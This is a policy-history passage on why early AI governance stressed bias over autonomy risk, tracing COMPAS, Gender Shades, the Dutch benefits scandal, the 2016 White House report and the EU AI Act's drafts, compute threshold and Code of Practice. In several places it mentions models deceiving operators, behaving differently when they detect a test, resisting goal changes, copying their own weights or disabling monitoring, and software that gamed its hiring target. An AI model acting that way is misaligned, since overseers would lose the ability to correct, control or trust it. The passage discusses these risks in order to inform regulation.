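The Department of Defense already had a rule for autonomous weapons. Since 2012, it had required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, once before formal development and again before the armed forces received it. People could support this demanding safeguard without believing in general AI. Governments also began informal talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. On 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments agreed to start developing international rules. They gave experts two years to draft the text and left open whether it will be legally binding.

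Most sets of principles also called for human oversight, but the phrase covers two different things. It can mean that someone refused a loan can ask a person to review the decision, which is the main idea in the Blueprint, or that an operator can notice what a system is doing and stop it. Letting people appeal to a human is valuable, but it doesn't stop an AI system that is deleting files. Counting calls for "human oversight" therefore overstates how much attention autonomy risk received.

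Officials mostly left out autonomy risk from software that is not part of a weapon, car or aircraft. That omission is narrower than neglecting autonomy in favor of bias, and an explanation should account for both the autonomy risks they covered and the ones they missed.

### Harm that people could document

Perhaps officials paid attention to bias simply because journalists and researchers kept finding it. If so, attention to bias should have risen after the main scandals, and documented accidents with autonomous machines should have similarly raised attention to autonomy. If the deflationary view was the cause, the scandals should have made little difference.

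The best-known case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American judges used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In May 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not charged with a new crime over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

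The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups, which was roughly true. Among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly, but their standards conflict whenever one group has a higher recorded reoffending rate.

For example, suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 250 of the 1,000 in group B. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 don't, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 people who won't reoffend. In group B it flags 250 people, of whom 150 reoffend and 100 don't, so it wrongly flags 13% of the 750 who won't. Unless the tool predicts perfectly, its designers can't remove this difference without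 making one of the other two rates unequal. The recorded reoffending rates may be unfair too, since they depend on whom the police arrest.

The COMPAS dispute gave researchers a precise problem to work on and gave campaigners two shocking numbers. Neither depended on whether COMPAS understood anything. It was a questionnaire with a scoring formula, and nobody in the dispute suggested that it had a mind.

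Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had a similar effect on facial analysis. They tested how accurately commercial software from three companies classified people as men or women, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Ulnicane and Aden (2023), in *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy*, credit studies like these with raising awareness of bias and shaping the discussion.

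The damage was far greater in the Netherlands. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, which ruined some families. From 2013 it used a model to choose which applications officials should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The official who checked the application didn't learn why the score was high. Harsh repayment rules and officials who ignored complaints also caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

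These dates limit what the scandals can explain. The Dutch government resigned after all the guidelines in the three counts had been published, so its resignation could only have influenced later laws. ProPublica's article came early enough to matter, and the National Science and Technology Council reported that people at its 2016 workshops often mentioned it. But the White House had published a report on algorithms and civil rights earlier in the month the article appeared, and had raised similar concerns about "big data" in 2014, so the scandals can't have put the subject on the White House's agenda, though they probably kept it there.

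Schiff's results also weaken this explanation. Only 10 of his 63 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, even though newspapers were full of stories about biased facial recognition and hiring software. Self-driving car crashes and the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either. Officials may have read about these events and warnings and thought them unsuitable for a strategy document, but the evidence that scandals moved federal officials is still weaker than one would expect. Even so, documented harm explains much of why bias came ahead of autonomy. By 2020 critics could cite several measured cases of biased software, but no comparable case of ordinary office software escaping its operators' control, because most such software only produced scores or labels.

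### The laws and agencies that already existed

If existing law set the priorities, we would expect officials to have concentrated on areas that already had a statute and an agency, including autonomous machines where a regulator covered them. We would also expect the rules on bias to predate the machine learning boom and to depend little on which technique a system uses.

American law banned discrimination in employment in 1964, and courts accepted in 1971 that a neutral-looking test could break that law through its effects. France restricted decisions based only on automatic processing in 1978, when machine learning was an obscure research topic. The EU adopted a general version of this restriction in 1995 and kept it in the General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. In the Dutch case, the privacy regulator didn't need an AI law to fine the tax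 authority €2.75 million in 2021 for the way it had processed nationality data.

Existing agencies also wrote some of the AI guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, whose sample includes documents from the data protection authorities of France, Norway, Singapore and the UK, found that such authorities tended to favour audits as a way to make AI fairer. This is unsurprising, since auditing is much of what they do. Defence ministries were responsible for autonomous weapons and transport departments for autonomous cars, but no agency was responsible for general-purpose software that might act against its operator's wishes, so nobody had the job of writing guidelines about it.

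Schiff suggests that broad ethical aims in US government-wide documents also became narrower when individual agencies took them up, because each agency worked with its usual goals and tools. A road safety agency knows how to regulate the safety of a self-driving car, but has no obvious way to deal with inequality across society.

This seems to be the best single explanation, since it accounts for autonomous weapons and vehicles as well as bias. The deflationary view would lead us to expect less concern about autonomy in general, so explaining why officials took it so seriously in those two areas requires an extra assumption. A defender could say that officials accepted that a narrow machine can kill people and rejected only the idea that software could plan or escape control. That is reasonable, but it makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, since software with those abilities had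 no regulator partly because people thought it was far off.

### Campaigners, companies and easy fixes

Another possibility is that more people were pressing for action on bias. Women's organisations, trade unions, civil rights groups and consumer groups all had members who might lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm. There were fewer organisations worried about general AI, and they were newer. If this explains the agenda, what a document covered should depend largely on who wrote it.

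Whether a document focused on bias depended to a large extent on who wrote it. In Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's sample, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now wrote about discrimination, while OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, wrote about general AI. Ulnicane and Aden started from 49 policy documents and found the most detailed discussions of bias in the annual reports of the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre founded by critics of the industry. The French data protection authority, the European Commission and the engineering society IEEE all cited those reports.

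The AI Now reports are an interesting test because they influenced others and their reasons are on record. They did not rest their case on AI being mere statistics, as we might expect if the deflationary view had pushed bias up the agenda. The 2017 report distinguished the statistical meaning of "bias", such as an unrepresentative sample, from the everyday meaning of unfair prejudice, and warned against limiting the discussion to the more neutral-sounding statistical sense. The institute traced biased AI to unequal societies, an unrepresentative workforce and weak regulation, an argument that a fixation on statistics would have weakened.

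But one of the institute's founders did hold the political part of the deflationary view. Kate Crawford, who co-wrote its 2016 report, argued in the New York Times that year that worries about superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted by Baum 2016 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). So some of the people who campaigned on bias also dismissed superintelligence. The documents don't show whether Crawford cared about bias because she thought superintelligence was remote. It seems much more likely that she would have cared about it anyway, given how much of her work is about power and inequality.

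Campaigners may also have had less influence in Washington than these examples suggest. Schiff found that proposals to involve experts from government and industry often named people, institutions and dates, while proposals to involve the public were vague. Only 13 of the 63 documents treated public opinion as a factor of interest.

Hagendorff argues that when companies publish ethical principles, they suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself and binding law is unnecessary. That explains why so much early AI policy was voluntary, but not why it paid more attention to bias than to autonomy. A company that dislikes regulation should dislike it for bias too, and arguably more, because a bias law would have affected products it was already selling. If industry had been the main influence, we would expect weak rules on both bias and autonomy. But concern about bias led to one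 of the few binding American AI laws of the period, New York's, though it turned out to be rather weak.

Industry did affect the wording. According to Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or unwanted bias. "Discrimination" is the word used in the statutes, so it was the one that could cost them money. Most of the documents' suggestions for technical ways to make AI more transparent also came from companies. By 2020 Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all built tools to check models for bias, so they could present bias as an engineering problem they were working to solve.

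This suggests another explanation, that people preferred problems with a known fix. Hagendorff noticed that the most common principles were those engineers could turn into mathematics, and Schiff thinks technical feasibility helped some ethical issues get into policy. We can distinguish this explanation from the deflationary one by looking at how people treated present-day harms that are hard to fix. A deflationist who wants policy to focus on current uses of AI should be keen to discuss them, while someone who wants tractable problems would leave them out along with general AI.

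The evidence favours tractability as the explanation for which subjects the documents covered. Only two of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines discussed hidden costs such as energy use and the poorly paid work of labelling data, though both were real in 2020 and the social critics had raised them against the industry. Hardly any of Schiff's documents proposed changes to taxes or the welfare state, although many warned that AI would disrupt jobs. Remoteness seems to have been only one reason for leaving a subject out, and many immediate problems seem to have been left out because nobody had a convenient solution.

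### Where the view probably mattered

The deflationary view may still have had an effect. It explains why officials felt able to set general AI aside better than it explains why bias was on the agenda, because the laws, the organisations and the evidence would have put bias there anyway. Several influential people and institutions justified setting general AI aside by saying it was remote, including the White House in 2016, Floridi before he joined the EU expert group, and Hagendorff when he reviewed the results. But they were usually making a forecast, and only sometimes a claim about what machines can understand.

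There is also little sign that officials took time or money from autonomy risk to spend on bias. Schiff's figures suggest that both subjects were competing with innovation, defence and the workforce, which had far more support. If people had talked less about bias, officials would probably have written more documents about growth.

Comparing governments with similar laws and similar scandals but different beliefs about general AI would be a better test for displacement. The UK comes close to this, since its 2018 Lords report and its 2021 strategy expressed quite different attitudes to general AI. The country had no AI-specific law after either. That is only one example, but it suggests that a change in stated beliefs was not enough to change the rules while AI systems were still fairly weak.

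### "Almost exactly the same policies"

In 2016, the White House argued that the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears of superintelligence were justified. It thought the best preparation was to address existing security, privacy and safety risks, and to invest in research on the longer term. If it was right, much of this dispute is irrelevant, and officials lost nothing by leaving general AI out of policy.

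Six days before the White House report appeared, Baum made a similar case. He thought the two camps could agree on persuading AI researchers to care more about social benefit, on technical safety research, and on building governments' expertise. For instance, an army wants a drone that attacks terrorists without killing civilians, and people worried about superintelligence want a machine that can pursue its goal without hurting anyone. Both need a method for avoiding harmful side effects. Baum concluded that governments should do more about both kinds of risk, whereas the White House concluded that the longer-term risk should have little impact on policy. The overlap supports Baum's conclusion at least as well as the White House's.

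Suppose a policy costs C. It brings a benefit N even if the fears are unjustified, and an extra benefit L if they are justified, which has probability p. The policy is worth adopting if N + pL is greater than C. If N alone is greater than C, the value of p doesn't matter, and the White House's argument works. The value of p also doesn't matter if even N + L is less than C, because then the policy is a bad idea. Otherwise, whether to adopt the policy depends on p.

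Many sensible policies are worthwhile even without any fear of superintelligence. Better computer security protects hospitals and banks today and would also make a dangerous model harder to steal. Hiring technical experts into government, tracking progress in AI, and developing safety engineering for cars and aircraft are also worthwhile. So is research on keeping systems under control, since narrow systems already had control problems, as illustrated by the example of a cleaning robot that might disable its own vision. These policies make up a large share of what the White House recommended, so the argument was a good one for much of the policy under discussion in 2016.

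It fails for requirements to report large training runs. A company that uses an enormous amount of computation to train a model harms nobody by doing so, and if AI stays narrow, a regulator would learn little of value from the report. The main reason to want such reports is that a very large run might produce a model with dangerous new abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a reporting system costs 10, has a benefit of 4 if AI stays narrow, and has an extra benefit of 100 if the fears are justified. The system is then worth having if the probability that they are justified is above 6%. The White House had called general AI within 20 years "very unlikely", which is compatible with a probability of 3% and also with one of 10%, so it doesn't settle whether the system is worth having.

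Early policy partly covered testing before release. Everybody wants manufacturers to test self-driving cars before selling them, and the Blueprint asked for tests showing that systems were safe and effective "based on their intended use". At a White House workshop in 2016, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, described the usual approach as listing the possible bad outcomes and writing a test for each. This works well if somebody can say what the system is for. But a model that can do many things may have worrying abilities that nobody intended to use, such as breaking into computers or behaving differently when it detects a test. A developer would test for such abilities only if it thought they were plausible.

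The argument also leaves out policies that speed AI up. The White House wanted more public money for basic AI research, more open data to train on, and faster adoption across government. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. This is good economic policy if the fears about AI are unjustified, but if they are justified, a government should at least ask which kinds of research it is speeding up and whether safety research is keeping pace.

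The White House wanted companies to warn it of approaching milestones, but it left this voluntary. It also noted that competition might make companies more secretive, and so make progress harder to monitor. Voluntary reporting works least well then, because the company closest to a breakthrough has the most to lose by telling anyone. A government can require reports only if it already has the legal power to do so, and passing such a law takes time.

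## How did the view shape the EU AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, spent three years amending it, and it entered into force in August 2024. Many of the drafts are public, so we can check what the negotiators assumed about AI at each stage.

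The 2021 proposal seems consistent with a deflationary view of AI. It treated AI as a set of programming techniques that people apply to tasks of their choosing, and it contained no rules for models without a particular task. But the EU already regulated toys and medical devices in much the same way, and some deflationists later demanded strict rules for general-purpose models.

### Techniques and objectives

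Under the proposal, software counted as AI if it could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and its developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The annex, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries: machine learning, methods that use logic and stored knowledge, and "[s]tatistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

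The annex put neural networks in the same legal category as regressions, which fits the claim that machine learning is statistics, although it listed statistics separately and didn't call machine learning a kind of statistics. Even the COMPAS questionnaire would probably have counted as AI. The Commission concluded that ordinary statistics may need regulating too, whereas people who say "it's just statistics" often mean that there is less to worry about.

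The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, came closer to the cognitive claim. It called AI "a very powerful family of computer programming techniques" and said in a footnote that it "cannot be directly compared or equated with human intelligence". But the same footnote compared an AI system to a brain with a body and a nervous system, and the main text said that AI, combined with robotics and connected devices, could increasingly do complex tasks far beyond human capacity. The assessment expressed more doubt about AI's likeness to a person than about its capabilities.

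They also noted that most AI systems still followed hand-written rules. In a survey of 9,640 European companies, the most common uses of AI were optimising processes or equipment and detecting anomalies, at 13% each. Anyone drafting a law with those figures in mind would have pictured specialised software, whatever they thought about machine understanding.

A list of techniques also helps companies tell whether a law applies to them, since it is easier to say whether a product uses machine learning than whether it is intelligent. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a paper he later updated to cover the proposal, Schuett (2019) argued that legislators should avoid the term "AI" because every existing definition was too vague and covered too much. For example, a program that plays games generates outputs for a human-defined objective but hardly needs regulating. He wanted laws to name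 the techniques, uses and capabilities that cause particular risks. The proposal relied on techniques and uses, and capabilities became a criterion only in the final Act.

The phrase "human-defined objectives" came from the definition of AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. It implies that people decide what a system should achieve. This was true of the fraud detectors of the time, because their engineers wrote down an objective function, and of the imaginary personnel software that withdrew vacancies to stop them becoming overdue, because the employer had chosen the target. So the wording still covered some autonomy risks.

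The definition fits badly with a system that learns aims in training that nobody specified. On a literal reading, such a system would not have counted as AI, so the law would not have covered the case that most worries people who expect AI to escape control. A court would probably have avoided this reading, because somebody always chooses how to train a system.

### Duties that depend on use

The proposal was use-based regulation, in which a system's purpose determines which rules apply to it. The Commission proposed banning a few uses, including social scoring by governments, a red line that its expert group had given up in 2019. It classed other uses as high-risk, including AI in products that already needed safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas, among them hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems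 would have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that a person could oversee and stop them. For most other AI, the Commission proposed only voluntary codes.

This assumes that the risk comes from the use and that the provider knows the use in advance. It also comes close to the political claim, though it doesn't ignore autonomy. The software that withdrew vacancies would probably have counted as high-risk, because recruitment was on the list, so its provider would have had to include a way to stop it. But if a factory used the same software to manage orders for spare parts, and it cancelled late orders instead of chasing them, none of those duties would apply, although the fault is the same.

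The drafters told providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to deal with the "possibly biased outputs" that feedback loops could produce. They didn't mention that a system in such a loop can also find a harmful way to reach its target.

### The toy-safety model

EU product law can explain nearly all of this without the deflationary view. Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting broad safety requirements in legislation and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. A framework adopted in 2008 standardised the procedure, and the European Commission says it now covers more than 20 sectors, including toys, radio equipment and electrical appliances. The manufacturer decides what the product is for, checks that it meets the requirements for that purpose, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can remove unsafe products from sale.

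The Commission copied this system for AI, including the CE mark. The most important concept it borrowed was "intended purpose", which the proposal defined as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is a sensible starting point for most products, since nobody can say whether a ladder is strong enough without knowing what load it will carry.

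Politicians had also asked for a law of roughly this kind. In October 2020, the EU's heads of government called for a clear decision on which AI applications were high-risk. Later that month, a statement from the Council presidency listed bias, opacity and the "partially autonomous behaviour" of some systems among the problems to address. The Commission responded to the concern about autonomy with oversight duties for particular uses.

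The deflationary view may have made it easier to overlook a problem with this approach. OpenAI had described GPT-3 almost eleven months before the proposal, and it could attempt tasks that its developers had never listed. Someone who saw GPT-3 as an early example of a new kind of software would have asked what its intended purpose was, but there was less reason to ask if it seemed to be a clever text generator. Experienced product safety lawyers might have missed the question anyway, since nearly all products have an intended purpose.

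### From exemption to partial coverage

National governments noticed the problem within months and first responded by exempting the models. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text that the Slovenian presidency circulated in November, introduced the term "general purpose AI systems" for systems that could perform widely applicable functions such as translation, question answering and image recognition. It treated these systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not by itself create any duties. A company that put its own name on such a system and offered it for a listed purpose would become the provider and have to meet all the requirements.

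This follows from the product-safety approach, but it gives the duties to a company that may be unable to perform them. A small firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's model can't examine that model's training data.

The presidency knew about generative AI when it exempted these systems. A year before ChatGPT's release, the same text added generative AI to the definition of an AI system, with text, video and images as examples. It also limited the definition to systems that work out how to reach their objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling", to exclude traditional software. Some of the most versatile systems met this narrower definition but were still exempt. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* found "lights and shadows" in the changes.

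After taking over the presidency, France reversed the exemption in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explained that the new draft covered general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses and gave their providers some of the usual duties. The Council of the EU (2022) also clarified that the bans and the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine applied to general-purpose systems. France's stated reason was "a fair sharing of responsibilities" between the companies in the supply chain, which doesn't depend on believing that the systems had become more intelligent.

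The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It left the Commission to adapt the duties for general-purpose AI later through implementing acts, Agence Europe reported. It also let developers avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The Council had by then been working on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI for more than a year, though people often describe them as a panicked response to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release made more people care about the rules.

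### Deflationists who wanted stricter rules

*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, April 2023) argued that the Council had not gone far enough and that the Act should cover general-purpose models from data collection onwards. Timnit Gebru had also co-written the "stochastic parrots" paper. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, the research centre whose reports on bias had influenced many officials, helped to lead the work.

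Gebru and colleagues argued that some harms come from the model itself. Models had produced hate speech and memorised phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Suppose ten companies build products on a model that has memorised people's phone numbers. Each company can try to filter the numbers out of its own product, but only the developer can retrain the model without them. If the law covers only the ten products, the developer earns money from all of them without being legally responsible for any.

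Critics objected strongly to the exception for developers who rule out high-risk uses. They compared it to privacy notices, which companies publish and hardly anybody reads. A developer could add one sentence to its documentation and pass the whole responsibility to smaller companies with less money and less access to the model.

They also warned legislators against writing a law about chatbots. They wanted the definition to include more mundane systems, such as "complicated statistical models" that a hospital could adapt to predict health risks or a government could use to allocate welfare benefits. This is a deflationary argument, since it means officials should not choose what to regulate based on an impressive demonstration, and it leads to more regulation.

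The brief doesn't discuss whether models understand anything. But Gebru had co-written a paper arguing that they don't, and Alex Hanna later wrote a book with Emily Bender, *The AI Con*, that attacks the industry's claims about its products. Their case for strict rules was about who should answer for harm and didn't depend on the models being intelligent. Among critics concerned with responsibility, the view that models don't understand went with demands for rules that apply directly to developers, so the view doesn't in itself lead to weak regulation.

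The brief does not list a model acting outside human control among its harms. Yet its signatories included Olle Häggström, Schuett and other researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks. They could agree with Gebru and colleagues that developers should have duties while disagreeing about their purpose. People worried about bias want developers to document their data, while those concerned with autonomy risk want tests of whether a model will deceive its operators. The brief left this open by recommending that the law not fix narrow evaluation methods, since experts had not agreed on any.

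The brief's influence is hard to gauge. Myers West said in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that attention to generative AI had given the issue "greater visibility". A few days after the brief's release, 12 members of the European Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023), their letter followed warnings that the technology could become "dangerously powerful", which was not the brief's argument.

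### Rules for the model itself

In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position that placed duties on developers of "foundation models". Stanford researchers had introduced the term in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Before releasing one, a developer would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts in testing. This was model-based regulation, because the duties depended on the model's properties and applied regardless of its use.

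Parliament also wanted foundation models to have appropriate levels of "corrigibility". In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Parliament didn't define the word and may have meant only that developers should be able to fix errors. Still, the word would have been an odd choice for someone who thought of a model as a passive tool.

France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023. They wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Their main concern was competitiveness, though their argument resembles the political claim. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers that would have had to follow the rules. The French government had brought general-purpose AI into the Council's draft a year and a half earlier, so a change in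 its view of machine understanding is unlikely to explain its objection.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition covers understanding in the sense of reliable performance, and the Act has no test for whether a model grasps meaning. Developers must write technical documentation, help the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A new AI Office in the Commission supervises the models, because the Council of the EU expected the new rules to need more centralised oversight than the national system for products provides.

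Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that arises from very advanced abilities and could spread widely through the products that use the model. They must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's introductory text, which explains the rules, mentions the risk of models copying themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In 2019, the EU's expert group had reduced autonomy risk to a short paragraph and a sceptical footnote. Now it was in a binding regulation, though mostly in the introductory text.

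### Ten to the power of 25

The Act presumes that a model has these advanced abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

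6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. GPT-3 would still count as a general-purpose model, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for models that generate text. Its developer would therefore have to provide the documentation but not run the tests for systemic risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, about 70 times the figure for GPT-3 and just over twice the threshold.

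The threshold is inconsistent with the deflationary forecast. If training a statistical model on more data only made it a better imitator, there would be little reason to treat a very large training run as a warning sign. Legislators who adopted the threshold were acting on the possibility that larger training runs of the same kind could produce dangerous abilities.

Gupta and colleagues think thresholds like this have "no basis in outcomes or technical reality". They point to an image-analysis model with 170 million parameters that scored 81.7 on a standard test, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The comparison is a weak objection to the Act, because the systemic-risk rules are about broad abilities, and a small specialised model can beat a large general one at its speciality without having broad abilities.

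Their point about efficiency is stronger. In less than a year, researchers raised the accuracy of one family of image classifiers from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting the computation by 42%. That saving seems to apply to running the classifiers, not training them, but the computation needed for training often falls for similar reasons. A model trained with 3 × 10²³ operations today will be much more capable than GPT-3 was, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more dangerous models.

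The main defence of the threshold is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts but can measure its abilities only afterwards. The Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it. This makes the threshold a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but a poor measure of danger.

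### A chatbot under five texts

Under the 2021 proposal, a general chatbot advertised as able to help with anything would have counted as an AI system because it used machine learning and generated content. It would not have counted as high-risk, because general assistance was not on the proposal's list of high-risk uses. The company offering it would have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious, but would not have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

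| Text | Main duties of the chatbot's developer |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Tell people that they are talking to a machine |
| Council, November 2021 | Possibly none, because general-purpose systems were exempt |
| Council, December 2022 | Tell people; meet adapted high-risk duties if the chatbot might serve such uses, unless the developer rules them out |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Tell people; test, document and register the underlying model |
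| Final Act, 2024 | Tell people; label generated content; document the model; above 10²⁵ operations, also assess and reduce systemic risks |

The use-based rules still apply. If an employer adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants, the final Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The proposal was less clear about this because it dealt with people who changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk.

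### Why "human-defined" disappeared

The OECD revised its definition of AI in November 2023. In the 2019 version, people define a system's objectives. The new version allows for "explicit or implicit objectives" and describes the system as inferring from its input what outputs to produce. It also adds content to the list of outputs and includes the point that systems vary in how much they adapt after deployment. Parliament had already used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in June, and the final AI Act uses it too.

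Stuart Russell and two colleagues explained the change on the OECD's website. They wrote that engineers can program an objective into a system, but the system can also acquire one that nobody stated. One of their examples was ChatGPT, whose objectives come partly from imitating human writing and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Its developers choose the texts and collect the ratings, but they don't specify everything the model will aim for.

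The OECD was careful not to imply that this gives a machine a will of its own, as a deflationist might object. It said in a 2024 memorandum that people can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development, though some systems develop implicit sub-objectives. This keeps the social critics' point that a person is responsible but drops the assumption that the person has specified what the system will do.

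The EU also abandoned its list of techniques. In 2021 the Commission had wanted to regulate statistics as AI, but its February 2025 guidelines on the new definition exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression because they don't go beyond "basic data processing". The Commission probably wanted to spare companies paperwork, but the law no longer fits the slogan that AI is "just statistics".

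### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how developers should assess systemic risk, so the AI Office asked independent experts to write a code of practice. They published it in July 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are meeting their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

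The safety chapter names four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, which is almost the same as autonomy risk. The possible causes it lists include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and self-replication.

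A developer has to describe how such harm could happen, test the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. If the risk exceeds that level, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. It must also report serious incidents quickly. It normally has five days to report a serious security breach, which can include a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

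None of this requires the developer to decide whether a model understands what it is doing. A test can show whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, and even a philosopher who thinks the model is only imitating stories about rebellious machines can accept the result. But the tests are still immature, and the developer chooses many of them.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The final version leaves it out of the four main risks, though developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others. One reason for the lower ranking is that the high-risk rules already cover discrimination in hiring, credit and similar uses, which made the change seem less serious.

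### The 2026 postponement

Those high-risk rules have yet to take effect. They were due to apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. By April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) reported agreement with Parliament on most of the proposal, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it delayed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

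The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. EU product law leaves the details to standards bodies, which had missed their original 2025 deadline. A standard for a fair hiring system is difficult to write because people disagree about which measure of fairness to use, as they did about COMPAS. Companies had also lobbied for more time, and many politicians wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on European business.

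The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The developer of a very large new model must therefore already assess whether people could lose control of it, while an employer that uses a biased model to rank applicants has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027. Readers of the 2021 proposal would hardly have expected this order. The delay came from the standards and the lobbying, so it doesn't show that the EU now considers autonomy risk more urgent than bias. Until the high-risk rules apply, rejected applicants have to rely mainly on EU discrimination and data protection laws that predate the 2021 proposal.

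## Did the claims about ability survive large language models?

The EU based its computation threshold on the expectation that larger training runs would bring broader and riskier abilities. Many early critics of machine learning expected otherwise. As of December 2026, there is enough evidence to judge most of their claims, although few of the critics worded them as predictions. For example, the claim that "these systems don't understand" can't be proved wrong until somebody specifies what a system would have to do, or contain, to count as understanding.

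Five claims mattered most in the policy debate:

- The White House wrote in 2016 that attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little headway.
- Zysman and Nitzberg wrote in 2020 that machine-learning systems work poorly on cases unlike those they have already seen.
- Pearl and Marcus argued in 2018 that systems which only fit data lack causal reasoning and common sense.
- Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone gives no access to meaning.
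- The White House also expected general AI to be at least decades away.

### One model, many tasks

The White House's first claim was correct about the past. If read as a forecast, it also implies that software would keep needing a separate solution for each task. The first serious evidence against this was GPT-3's few-shot learning, its ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input. In one test, a system has to supply the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. GPT-3 got 86% right after seeing a few examples, compared with 68% for the best earlier system. But it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

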